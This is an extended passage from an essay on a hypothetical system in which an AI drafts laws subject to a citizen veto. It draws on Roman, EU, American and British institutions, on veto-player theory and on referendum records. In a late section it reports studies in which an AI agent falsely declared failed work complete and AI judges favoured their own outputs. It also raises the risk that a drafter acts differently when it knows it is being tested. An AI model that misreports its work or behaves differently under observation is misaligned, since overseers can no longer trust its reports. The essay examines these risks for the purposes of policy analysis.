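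The models do not show that an AI drafter's goals would differ from those of voters. It has no salary or department to enlarge, and a mandate to follow the median citizen's wishes would give it no reason to propose 70. Voters could check the results for signs of exploitation, as Romer and colleagues did in New York. Law after law passing with 51% would be suspicious. But a drafter that anticipated this check could propose 60, win by a larger margin, and still spend 50% more than the median citizen wanted.

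## What do existing bodies with sole rights to draft or propose law show?

Several human institutions let one body draft laws and another block them, and outright vetoes are rare in all of them. If citizens almost never reject a law, they may have the drafter well under control, since a drafter that expects a veto will ask for less, or they may be unable to say no.

| | Who drafts | Who can block | If nobody acts |
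|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | An elected magistrate | Citizens voting in an assembly; any of ten tribunes | The bill fails |
| European Union | The European Commission | The Council and the European Parliament | The proposal fails |
| US regulations | A federal agency | Congress and the president together; the courts | The rule takes effect |
| Most British statutory instruments | A minister's department | Either house of Parliament; the courts | The instrument stands |

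Rome and the EU resemble the approval version of the model regime, while American and British regulations resemble the challenge version.

Counting vetoes can't distinguish a veto power that drafters fear from one they can ignore. Better evidence is whether drafters drop or rewrite proposals when people object, and whether they behave differently when others gain or lose the power to block them. Oregon's safety net provided such evidence, because school budgets changed once a "no" vote had less severe consequences.

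### Roman magistrates

A Roman magistrate who wanted a new law posted the text in public, waited three market days and then asked an assembly to vote on it. Citizens could not amend the text. In the late Republic, each voter marked a tablet either "as you ask" or, roughly, "leave it as it was", so a "no" was a vote to keep the existing law, which was the reversion point.

Ancient writers record few rejections, though their accounts are patchy. In 200 BC, soon after a long war with Carthage, the Roman assembly refused to declare war on Philip V of Macedon. According to the historian Livy, the consul then told citizens at a public meeting that their only choice was whether to fight Philip in Macedonia or in Italy. They voted again and approved the war. The consul won by making the alternative look worse, like an Oregon school board warning of closures.

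Magistrates often held such meetings before a vote and could learn there how a bill was likely to fare. Egon Flaig argues in *Ritualisierte Politik* (2003) that rejections were so rare because sponsors gave up bills that crowds received badly. A land bill proposed by the tribune Servilius Rullus seems to fit this explanation. Cicero attacked it in front of the people in 63 BC, and it apparently never came to a vote. But another tribune had threatened to veto it, so that threat, rather than the crowd, may have stopped Rullus. Henrik Mouritsen, in *Plebs and Politics in the Late Roman Republic* (2001), doubts that these crowds represented the citizens, since their meeting places could hold only a small fraction of the citizen body.

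Roman voters had a choice of proposers. By the late Republic, about twenty magistrates a year could put bills to an assembly. They usually came from wealthy families, but they had to win election, and Pettit points out that every rank had several competing officials. If the consuls wouldn't propose land reform, a tribune could, as Tiberius Gracchus did in 133 BC. When another tribune vetoed the bill, Gracchus persuaded the assembly to remove that tribune from office, and the bill passed. Romans therefore had some remedy for false negatives, which citizens with a single drafter would lack.

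### The European Commission

Under the EU treaties, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the exclusive right to propose most legislation, known as the right of initiative. The Council of member states' ministers and the directly elected European Parliament can both amend a proposal, and both must normally agree to it.

The Council can usually accept a Commission proposal by a qualified majority (55% of the states, with 65% of the population), but for most of the procedure it needs unanimity to amend one against the Commission's wishes. If the Commission proposed spending 60 on water mains and all the governments but one preferred 50, they might still end up with 60. The unanimity requirement doesn't apply in the last stage of bargaining between the Council and Parliament, so the Commission has less power than the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

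Outright rejection is uncommon. In 2005 Parliament rejected a software patents directive by 648 votes to 14, and in 2023 it rejected a plan to halve chemical pesticide use. The Commission abandoned the pesticide plan the following February, during a wave of farmers' protests. More often, the Council and Parliament rewrite a proposal or leave it undecided until the Commission withdraws it. The Commission's work programme for 2015 listed 80 pending proposals to withdraw or amend, although many were out of date. The number of rejections therefore understates how often proposals are blocked, and the Commission has good reason to find out what governments will accept before it proposes anything.

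National parliaments have a weaker power. Since 2009 they have had eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each country's parliament has two votes. If a third of all the votes go against a proposal (a quarter for some police and justice matters), the Commission must review it, a procedure called the yellow card. The Commission can then keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but it must give reasons.

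National parliaments first triggered a yellow card in 2012. Five years earlier, in the *Viking* and *Laval* cases, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that industrial action could unlawfully restrict companies' freedom to operate across borders. The Commission responded by proposing a regulation, known as Monti II, which stated that neither the right to strike nor this freedom took priority over the other. Trade unions feared that it would entrench the judgments. Parliamentary chambers in 12 countries cast 19 of the 54 votes against it, one more than a yellow card required.

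The Commission withdrew the proposal that September. It denied any breach of subsidiarity and said that the proposal was unlikely to win enough political support in Parliament and the Council. Every government had to agree to this measure, so any one of them could have blocked it. Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat, in *"Yellow Card, but No Foul"* (2013), also saw no breach and thought that the national parliaments had really been objecting to the proposal's content.

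The outcomes of the next two yellow cards make it doubtful that Monti II was a victory for the national parliaments. Parliaments objected in 2013 to a European public prosecutor's office and in 2016 to new pay rules for workers posted abroad. The Commission kept both proposals, and both eventually became law in some form. A group of willing states could set up the prosecutor's office without the others, and a qualified majority could pass the pay rules, so the objectors could not stop either. Three cases can't prove much, but they suggest that the Commission gives way when objectors can block a law and otherwise only replies to them.

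The Commission's monopoly can also produce false negatives. Parliament, the Council or a million citizens can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may decline to make one. Right2Water, the first citizens' petition to qualify, called for legislation to implement a human right to water. In its 2014 reply, the Commission did not promise such a law. In 2018 it proposed new drinking-water rules that included duties to improve access, and the rules became law in 2020.

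Some scholars consider the EU's many checks democratic enough. Andrew Moravcsik points to the large majorities it requires and to elected governments' control over it. Giandomenico Majone argues that a body which mainly regulates markets does so better at a distance from party politics. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006) that democracy also requires a contest between rival leaders and programmes, with an opposition that voters could put in charge, and that the EU offers far too little of this. They argue that it would not be enough for EU policies to match what most citizens want, since a benevolent ruler's policies might do so too. A democracy needs a mechanism that reliably keeps policy in line with what citizens want. People also partly work out what they want by listening to rivals argue, so their present wishes are a poor guide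 to what they would want after a real contest.

This argument applies more strongly to the model regime, which has fewer checks than the EU and possibly no contest at all. It also weakens the case for a drafter that follows the median citizen's wishes. If that citizen wants to spend 40 on water mains, in a democracy she would have heard one party argue for 80 and another for 10, and might have changed her mind. If the drafter's proposal of 40 is the only one, it reflects a preference that no rival has tried to change.

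### American regulations

Congress cannot write every technical standard, so it lets agencies make rules on matters such as clean air, within limits set by statute. Mark Seidenfeld's *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992) defends this arrangement on republican grounds. He starts from the idea that law should come from public deliberation about the common good, and asks which institution is best placed to deliberate. He thinks agencies are, because they have expert staff with different professional outlooks, must answer public comments with reasons, and are supervised by the president, Congress and the courts. Members of Congress face pressure from elections and interest groups, and often bargain when they should reason, while judges are remote from the public and lack technical knowledge. Seidenfeld admits that real agencies often fall short of this ideal, and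 wants procedures that would open them to a wider range of interests.

An AI drafter could easily meet part of this standard by giving every comment a reasoned answer. But Seidenfeld also relies on people with different training having to persuade one another before an agency issues a rule, and several copies of one system might not disagree in the same useful way. He also does not defend agencies that choose their own mandates.

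The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gave Congress a quick way to veto agency rules. Its sponsors hoped that the public would use it to alert "politically accountable, elected officials" to worrying rules (quoted in Cramer 2026, which defends the Act). Members of Congress have 60 working days to introduce a resolution against a rule. The Senate can pass it by a simple majority after at most ten hours' debate, whereas most bills effectively need 60 of the 100 senators. The resolution must strike down the whole rule. If the president signs it, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" without new authority from Congress. This stops agencies from resubmitting the same rule, as some Oregon school boards did with budgets after losing a vote, but it may also block a better version of the policy.

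Congress and successive presidents had overturned 42 rules by 11 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. They have since overturned a 43rd, a 20-year ban on mineral leasing in part of a Minnesota national forest (White House, *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law*, 2026). Two more resolutions, which passed the Senate on 3 December 2026 and went to the president, would overturn federal approval of Californian pollution rules for ships in port and for harbour craft, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts more than 109,000 rules issued by agencies between 1996 and March 2025, so this veto has overturned roughly one rule in 2,500.

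Congress rarely vetoes a rule, mainly because the resolution needs the president's signature. The American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks these resolutions, notes that presidents are very unlikely to sign away rules issued by their own administrations. Congress can override a president only with two-thirds of the votes in both houses. Presidents have vetoed 17 resolutions, and none of them took effect. The Act therefore works mostly when the presidency changes party and the new president's party controls both houses. The new Congress can then vote to overturn rules issued in roughly the last 60 working days of the old one. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reports that, by February 2026, Democrats had not managed to pass any resolutions against President Trump's current rules.

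The power therefore has almost no force against a sitting administration, but it has real force against an outgoing one, and there is good evidence that agencies anticipate it. Richard Revesz ran the White House office that reviews major rules under President Biden. In The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), he says the administration finished its most important rules early in 2024, before the exposed period began on 16 August. For later rules, his office considered how likely Congress was to overturn each one. Congress overturned only two of the more than 100 major rules that agencies issued in that period without a court-ordered deadline. It overturned another 11 rules in the ordinary way, but these had either been issued under a court's deadline or never gone through his office. Revesz is assessing his own work, but the fact that he did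 not control the timing of most of the overturned rules supports his account.

But the administration was mostly timing its rules to avoid the next Congress. Finishing a rule in April instead of September protects it from that Congress without making it any more acceptable to its members. This falls short of Pettit's inhibitory control, because the drafter submitted the same rule while the reviewers were friendlier. An AI drafter that could write a rule in minutes could very easily time rules this way.

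Congress has extended the veto to decisions that agencies had never treated as rules. Nine of the 22 resolutions signed in 2025 targeted such decisions. Three of the nine struck down permission for California to set stricter vehicle-emission standards, although the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had both said that the permissions were not rules. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform told Brugger that the loophole would grow until it "functionally becomes lawmaking". Supporters reply that elected politicians should be able to review more of what agencies do. The wider veto gives agencies more to fear, but people who rely on a decision can't be sure it will stand, even years later. Some time limits still apply. *Congress out of time to roll back Biden-era monument plans* (Yachnin, 2026) reports that in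 June 2026 Senator Mike Lee said it was too late to use the Act against land-use plans for a national monument in Utah.

### British statutory instruments

British ministers make more than a thousand statutory instruments in a typical year, under powers that Acts of Parliament give them. Most of the instruments that Parliament checks follow the negative procedure, under which the text stands unless either house votes to annul it, normally within 40 days. Parliament can reject an instrument but almost never has the power to amend it.

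The House of Commons last annulled a statutory instrument in October 1979, when it voted down one on paraffin prices. By the Hansard Society's count, the two houses together rejected fewer than 20 of about 170,000 instruments between 1950 and 2015, or roughly one in 10,000. The count includes both instruments that needed Parliament's approval and those it could annul.

In the Commons, the veto looks almost unusable. The minister's party normally has a majority there, and the government controls most of the timetable, so it can let the 40 days run out without a debate. Ministers therefore have little reason to fear a vote. They do correct instruments after parliamentary committees find mistakes, but the committees achieve this by embarrassing the department, which does not require a veto.

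The House of Lords is different because governments usually lack a majority there, so the threat of a veto can change policy. In February 2000, peers annulled the rules for London's first mayoral election in a dispute over free mailings for candidates, and the government agreed to pay for a booklet of candidates' statements. In October 2015, they refused to approve cuts to tax credits, which top up low wages, until the government had a plan to protect those who would lose money. The chancellor abandoned the cuts a month later.

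The government also responded to the defeat by commissioning a review, which recommended letting the Commons overrule the Lords on statutory instruments. Ministers eventually dropped the idea, but peers have long known that they could lose their veto if they used it freely. They may therefore rarely use it because they fear how the government, which drafts the instruments, would respond. Citizens in the model regime could be deterred in the same way if the drafter wrote the laws on how many signatures a popular vote needs.

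### Where an AI drafter differs

All of these human drafters could lose their jobs or their powers. Roman magistrates served for a year and needed votes to win another office. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and in 1999 the Commission resigned when it faced dismissal. Congress and the British Parliament can repeal the statutes that let agencies and ministers make rules, or write the rules themselves. In the model regime, citizens cannot remove the drafter, take away its powers or write the rules themselves unless they elect whoever sets the drafter's mandate.

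Even then, they would need to know when to use the power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the body they rely on, assess its performance and take its authority back. If the gap in ability were large enough, the drafter would understand its overseers much better than they understood it. The Commission's officials may know more about pesticides than most ministers do, but the ministries have their own specialists who can argue with those officials.

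With an AI drafter, however, it would be easier to tell whether a veto was influencing the drafter or having no effect. Nobody can rerun 2012 to see what the Commission would have done about Monti II without the yellow card. But investigators could rerun an AI drafter, as they could to test it for bias against the farmer's province, and compare the water laws it wrote with and without the popular vote in force. If the laws were identical, either the drafter already wanted what voters would accept or the veto was having no effect. Investigators could then change the mandate to one that voters disliked, which would help to show which explanation was right. The test would work only if the drafter did not realize it was being tested, or behaved the same way when it did.

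## What does a citizen veto cost in the quality of policy?

A veto that keeps a drafter in check can still make policy worse, because voters can use it to block good laws as well as bad ones. How much they lose this way depends on who else has a veto, what voters know about their own prospects, and how good the drafts were.

### Each veto narrows what can pass

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) compares very different constitutions by their capacity to change policy. He counts veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before policy can change. A president who has to sign bills is one, and so is each party that a coalition government needs for its majority. The current policy's winset is the set of policies that every veto player would accept in its place. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it.

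Take the spending on water mains again, which can range from 0 to 100 million a year. The country now spends 10 million and the median citizen wants 40, so she will accept anything from 10 to 70. Suppose a council of provinces that wants 20 must also agree. It will accept 10 to 30, so only amounts in that range can pass. If a finance board that wants 5 also gets a veto, nothing can change, because the board will accept only cuts and the others will accept only increases.

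| Who must agree | Favourite | Would accept | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 40 | 10–70 | 10–70 |
| Council of provinces as well | 20 | 10–30 | 10–30 |
| Finance board as well | 5 | 0–10 | No change from 10 |

An extra veto doesn't always hurt citizens. If the drafter wants 80 and only citizens can block the proposal, the drafter gets 70, as in the agenda-setter model. Adding the council's veto lowers the result to 30, which is much closer to the median citizen's preferred 40. Adding the finance board's veto as well eliminates the whole improvement.

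Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) shows that a new veto player has no effect if its favourite policy lies between those of existing veto players. A body that wanted 30 would accept anything from 10 to 50, which includes everything the citizens and the council could agree on. In a country whose laws already need the consent of parties on both sides of the median voter, a popular veto would therefore often be redundant. The model regime has no such parties, so the popular veto does most of the blocking and causes most of the loss in policy quality.

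Low turnout can make the veto stricter than it looks. Suppose the approval version required a yes from half of all registered citizens, rather than half of those voting. If a third of them stayed at home, a law would need three-quarters of the votes cast, and if half did, it would need every vote. Tsebelis describes the same problem in the European Parliament, where some decisions need a majority of all members and many are often absent.

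Studies of real legislation mostly fit the theory. Tsebelis counted important labour laws in sixteen European countries and found fewer where the veto players were further apart politically. In 1987 the European Community's governments agreed to take many decisions by qualified majority, so that no single government could block them. They then passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years.

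But passing fewer laws doesn't necessarily make policy worse. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tend to keep their existing budget policies, so Italy kept its large deficits and Switzerland its small ones. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation in 87 countries, with federal structures helping to keep it low in rich countries and high in developing ones. Tsebelis therefore declines to call policy stability good or bad, because whether people want a policy to last depends on whether they like it. In the dry country, the present policy is getting worse because the groundwater keeps falling while the price of water stays the same.

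### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

Voters can reject a law that would have benefited most of them, even if they are well informed and think clearly. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows this with a simple example, adapted here to water policy with rounder numbers. A hundred people vote on a law that would end the farm discount on water. Forty live in towns and are sure to gain 1 each. The other 60 are farmers. Twenty of them will find a crop that pays better with less water and will gain 1 each, while 40 will find nothing suitable and will lose 1 each. Everyone knows these totals, but no farmer knows which group he will be in.

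Each farmer has one chance in three of gaining 1 and two chances in three of losing 1, so his expected loss is a third. All 60 farmers vote no, and the law fails. If it had passed, 60 people would have gained and 40 lost, so a majority would have voted to keep it.

Fernandez and Rodrik had trade reform in mind. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened their economies against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender. These cases are weak evidence for freeing the AI drafter from any veto, because they are famous only because the reforms lasted, and authoritarian governments have also imposed many policies that nobody came to defend.

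Uncertainty can also get a bad law passed. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 30 people will gain a lot and 70 will lose a little. Most of them don't know which group they will be in. These people correctly expect a small gain on average, so they vote yes. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that democracies can correct this mistake more easily than the mistake of rejecting a good law. Once the 70 find out that they have lost, they can vote for repeal, but if a law is rejected, people never find out how it would have affected them.

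In the model regime, by contrast, citizens can stop a new law but cannot propose repealing an old one, so the 70 losers have to wait for the drafter to act. But the drafter can bring back a good law that voters have rejected. It could try the new farm price in one province first, so that farmers elsewhere could see how it affected people like them.

The drafter could also tell each farmer in advance how he would do, which an AI with access to farm records might predict fairly well. In the first example, this would turn a 60–40 defeat into a 60–40 victory. But uncertainty can also protect people, as Ciccone (2004) points out in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*. Suppose a law would give 1 each to 60 people and take 2 each from the other 40, for a net loss of 20. If everyone knew their own result, the law would pass by 60 to 40. If nobody did, each voter would expect to lose 0.2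 and they would all reject it.

Ciccone also disputes the claim that uncertainty must favour the status quo even when voters can repeal a law. People adapt to a law once it passes, so a farmer who has already paid to replant his fields may vote to keep a law he would have opposed had he known the cost beforehand. Uncertainty about personal gains and losses therefore makes the popular veto less accurate, but it doesn't always lead voters to reject too many laws.

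### When a veto pays for itself

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how accurate voters would have to be. Suppose a share p of the drafter's laws are good and the rest are bad. Compared with present policy, a good law brings a gain of G and a bad one a loss of L. Citizens veto a share v_b of the bad laws and a share v_g of the good ones.

For each draft, the veto saves (1 − p) × v_b × L on average by stopping bad laws and costs p × v_g × G by stopping good ones. It pays for itself if the saving is larger than the cost, which means:

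v_b / v_g > pG / ((1 − p)L)

The left-hand side measures how well voters tell bad drafts from good ones, and it would be 1 if they vetoed at random. The right-hand side is the accuracy they need.

| Share of good drafts | Accuracy needed if L = G | Accuracy needed if L = 10G |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 |

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 laws, of which 950 are good, and voters block 40% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones. Although voters are ten times as likely to block a bad law as a good one, they block 38 good laws and only 20 bad ones. The veto leaves the country worse off if a bad law does only as much harm as a good one does good, but it is well worth having if a bad law does ten times as much harm.

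Judged on quality alone, then, a veto becomes harder to justify as the drafter improves. Voters may also become less accurate, because the few bad laws left will probably be those whose faults are hardest to see. The case for a veto is strongest where a mistake would be very harmful or impossible to undo, such as a law that let salt water into the aquifer.

The rule assumes that people know how good the drafter is. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that its training went wrong and only 20% of its drafts are good. The expected share of good drafts then falls from 95% to 87.5%, and the accuracy needed when L = G falls from 19 to 7. Voters who are ten times likelier to stop a bad law than a good one now meet the standard, so a veto partly protects people if they have misjudged the drafter.

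The calculation also leaves out inhibitory control. If the prospect of a veto led the drafter to raise its share of good drafts from 90% to 95%, there would be 50 more good laws and 50 fewer bad ones in every thousand. With L = G, that gain would be about five times the net loss from voters' mistakes. But the drafter might also shelve good laws that it expected voters to reject, and nobody would count those as vetoes.

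### Delay and early warning

Citizens need time to read a law and collect signatures. If every law waits six months and would otherwise have been in force for twenty years, each good law loses 2.5% of its benefit. Across the 912 good laws that survive in the example, the loss equals the full benefit of about 23 laws, which is more than the 20 bad ones that voters stopped. An AI could make up for some of this delay by drafting faster. A law that took a day to write and six months to challenge might still take effect sooner than one from an ordinary parliament. But some measures, such as emergency water rationing, lose most of their value if they are delayed at all.

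Delay also gives opponents bargaining power, even if they would lose a vote. Tsebelis notes that Britain's House of Lords has killed bills that it could only delay, by holding them up until an election. The bottling companies could similarly threaten to collect signatures against the water law unless it exempts them. The drafter may give in to avoid months of delay. The veto would then produce the kind of false positive it is supposed to prevent.

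Challenges can also reveal mistakes before they do much harm. American agencies often improve their proposed rules after reading public comments. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, cites a survey of 52 federal offices by Congress's auditors. Almost all of the offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their final rules.

Early warning could be more useful with an AI drafter, because one system writing every law may repeat the same mistake in many of them. A drafter that set the water allowance per household instead of per person might do the same for electricity and rubbish collection. Suppose ten laws share a fault, and citizens have a 10% chance of stopping each one. They then have about a 65% chance of stopping at least one, after which the drafter could correct the others. But it can do so only if it learns what was wrong. The large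 family's complaint to the ombudsman would explain the fault, while a national vote against the tariff would show only that most voters disliked something about it.

Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, worries that AI will weaken these warnings. A detailed comment used to take time and money, so it suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. If anyone can produce one in seconds, officials have less reason to take it seriously. Thousands of genuine signatures are still hard to collect, so the popular vote may remain a useful signal for longer than written comments do, although it gives officials much less detail.

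### Would AI write better policy?

The 95% figure was only an assumption, and there seems to be no good evidence on how AI-written laws perform once in force. Most studies test whether a model can produce a competent policy document, and AI does well at this. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that, of all policymaking tasks, models may currently be best at drafting, by which it means producing fluent first drafts, clarifying muddled text and adapting it for different readers.

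Writing the official reasons for a bill is closer to what the AI drafter would do. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasons for 15 Romanian bills with the official ones. The best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning. They did worse on politically unusual bills, where they could produce plausible reasons with no basis in the facts. The test rewards agreement with the official reasons, so a model that replaced a bad official argument with a better one would have lost marks.

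Grading is a problem throughout this research. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) found that AI judges gave good scores to AI-written recommendations, but two of the three judging models gave higher scores to recommendations they had written themselves. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), an AI judge came within a point of human experts' scores 94% of the time. That judge checked for key points from a reference answer, and no such answer exists for questions like how many farms to give up to save an aquifer.

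*Street-Level AI* (2025) did test that sort of judgment, by asking language models to rank people by their need for housing help. The models' rankings had almost no relation to the official scoring systems, and sometimes went in the opposite direction. They were also a poor guide to who got help. These were older models with no special preparation, and the official scores could be wrong. But local people and politicians had argued over how to weigh different kinds of need, and the models did not reproduce what they had settled on.

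Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a general explanation for such mixed results. They accept that AI is improving rapidly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. Policy involves both kinds. A program can check that a water law cites the right statutes and that its prices add up to the promised revenue, but it takes years to learn whether farmers adapt, and no program can check how much their livelihoods should count.

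Their main evidence comes from research on AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 for running the model. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Repeating one experiment with a different company's model produced a similar result.

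The agents' response to criticism is especially relevant to a regime that relies on challenge. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents added caveats but kept the same unpromising approach. A drafter that behaved like this might answer the farmer's objection by adding a paragraph about the effect on dry provinces, without changing the tariff.

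The experiment covered only two papers, neither about policy, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. All three people who wrote about the chasm also worked on the experiment, so it isn't independent support for their view. The researchers planned to repeat it with newer models, and models are improving so fast that the results could soon be out of date.

Two other findings suggest that a policy shouldn't be judged by how it reads. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in tests on models from 2024 and 2025, reviewers rated AI research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared and the human projects scored higher. The paper also reports that in one set of tests, the AI declared the work complete at the end of 641 of 849 failed runs. Someone would therefore need to verify an AI drafter's claim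 that it had checked a law.

Similarly, Broughel argues that if agency officials' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway. He was answering a more hopeful essay by the legal scholar Nick Caputo, who replied that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine those decisions.

AI probably already writes more consistent legal text than an overworked ministry, at least when someone gives it clear instructions and the right documents. The evidence does not yet show that it chooses better policies, so weakening the veto now on the assumption that 95% of drafts will be good would be unwise. If AI becomes that reliable at open-ended work, the case for the veto will rest much more on freedom than on quality.

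### Moderate and radical dispersal of power

Critics of divided government have long feared that it cannot act. Thomas Hobbes wrote that "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and modern critics cite gridlock in Washington. Pettit replied in 2024 that gridlock comes from dispersing power radically, as the United States does, and that a country can avoid it by dispersing power moderately, as Australia does.

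Australia has independent courts, a central bank, an electoral commission, auditors and ombudsmen, but a party there can still promise a programme and carry it out. The prime minister needs majority support in the lower house, so members of the governing side tend to vote together rather than risk bringing down their own government. Members of the US Congress can vote as they like without bringing down the president, so a bill may fail within the majority party, in either chamber or by presidential veto. Pettit thinks this freedom also helps lobbyists, who sometimes need to win over only one legislator in Washington but have to persuade a minister or a whole party in Canberra.

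Veto-player theory largely supports Pettit. A statistics office or an ombudsman disperses power without having to agree to new laws, so it doesn't shrink the winset, the set of policies that can replace the status quo. Most of the bodies Pettit wants would cause little gridlock, which comes from bodies that can block legislation and disagree with one another.

Comparing two countries is a weak test, though. Tsebelis complained in 1995 that people who compared Britain with the United States could not tell which of the countries' many differences mattered, and the same is true of comparisons with Australia. Pettit calls his own explanation tentative and subject to empirical checking. American history also complicates his explanation, because David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled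 both. Tsebelis answers that important bills nearly always need support from both parties anyway, because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold. If he is right, some American gridlock comes from a rule the Senate could change without giving up the separation of powers.

Moderate dispersal also has drawbacks. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later, undermining investments people had made because of it. The system can still deadlock. In 1975 the Senate refused to pass the budget, and the crisis ended when the governor-general dismissed the prime minister.

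The model regime looks moderate when measured by the number of bodies that can block a law. The farmers' lobby would have to persuade a majority of voters, which is harder than persuading one senator. But Australian governments settle most disputes with the Senate because they want to keep their promises before the next election. An AI drafter could write a compromise in minutes, but it would look for one only if its mandate gave it a reason to.

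General gridlock therefore seems less likely than repeated deadlock on particular subjects, such as farm water, where most voters expect to lose from any change. Someone would still have to decide those subjects, and Tsebelis argues that judges and officials gain power when legislators can't agree. He points out that the US Supreme Court, rather than Congress, took the first big steps against school segregation. If voters kept rejecting new water laws, officials could shrink the farm discount by gradually counting fewer properties as farms under the existing law, and citizens would have no new law to veto.

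## What has happened where citizens can strike down laws by popular vote?

Swiss voters have been able to strike down federal laws since 1874, and voters in Italy, Uruguay and 23 American states have similar powers. Voters use these powers far more often than the US Congress uses its veto over regulations or the British Parliament uses its veto over statutory instruments.

An optional referendum, which Americans call a veto referendum, is a vote on a law that the legislature has already passed, held only if enough citizens sign a petition for it. It is the closest existing equivalent to the popular vote in the model regime. In a popular initiative, citizens put their own text to a vote. A compulsory referendum needs no signatures and usually happens because parliament wants to change the constitution. Researchers often pool all three as "direct democracy", so a finding that seems to be about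 vetoes may be about initiatives.

### Rules and records

| | To force a vote | To strike down the law | Votes | Laws struck down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 50,000 signatures (about 1% of voters) in 100 days | More votes against it than for it | 200 (1874–2021) | 84 |
| Italy | 500,000 signatures (about 1% of voters) or five regional councils | A majority for repeal and a turnout above half | 77 (1974–2025) | 23 |
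| 23 US states | Varies by state | Usually a simple majority | 530 (1906–2024) | 344 |
| Uruguay | Signatures from 25% of voters within a year | A majority for repeal | 4 (1989–2022) | 2 |

About 6% of the Swiss parliament's decisions have gone to an optional referendum, according to Swissinfo, the country's international broadcaster. Voters rejected 42% of those, or roughly one in 40 of all decisions. The equivalent figures are about one in 2,500 for American regulations and one in 10,000 for British statutory instruments.

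The signature requirement matters even at this low level. Bühlmann reports in *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr seit 2012* that in 2014 opponents of a tax agreement with the United States collected only 35,264 signatures in time, while opponents of buying Gripen fighter jets collected 65,384. Voters then rejected the jets. The tax agreement did not go to a vote, but it would have under the rule before 1977, when 30,000 signatures were enough.

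Swiss voters have recently upheld several laws. They narrowly approved a state-run electronic identity card in September 2025 and backed separate taxation of spouses in March 2026. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% supported looser rules on arms exports, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export rules* (2026). The same day, 55.2% rejected a rise in value-added tax to help pay for an extra monthly pension each year, which voters had granted in 2024. Neither the pension vote nor the tax vote was a veto in the sense used here, because the pension began as an initiative and the tax rise needed a compulsory referendum. But they illustrate a danger for any drafter who separates a benefit from its funding, since pensioners keep the payment and parliament has to find the money elsewhere.

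Italians can repeal laws in force by popular vote, except on matters such as taxes, budgets and treaties. The result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes, which gives people who want to keep a law a reason to stay at home. Suppose 40% of the electorate wants to repeal a law and 20% wants to keep it. If they all vote, turnout is 60% and the law is repealed, but if the 20% stay at home, turnout is 40% and the law survives. Of the 39 repeal questions put to Italians since 1997, only four reached the required turnout, all of them in June 2011. Two of those four repealed rules that pushed local authorities to open water services to private companies and guaranteed a return on capital through water bills. In June 2025 five questions, four on employment law and one on citizenship, failed with a turnout of about 30%, although most of those who voted wanted repeal.

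Turnout in Swiss popular votes averaged 49.7% over five years (Federal Statistical Office, *Politics*, 2024). A Swiss vote with average turnout would therefore be invalid under the Italian rule.

Italian voters can also repeal part of a law, which sometimes lets them write a new one. In 1993 they deleted words from the Senate's electoral law, which turned a largely proportional system into a largely majoritarian one. If the water law gave each person a cheap block "up to one block per household", voters could give the family of seven the tariff it needed by deleting the quoted words. Citizens in the model regime couldn't do this.

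Voters in American states have struck down 65% of the laws they voted on, which is unsurprising because signature drives tend to pick out unpopular laws. Ballotpedia's *List of veto referendum ballot measures* reports that voters struck down tax laws in 61 of 83 votes. High signature thresholds make these votes rare. Wyoming requires signatures equal to 15% of the ballots cast at the last election, according to Ballotpedia's *Veto referendum*, and has held only one veto referendum.

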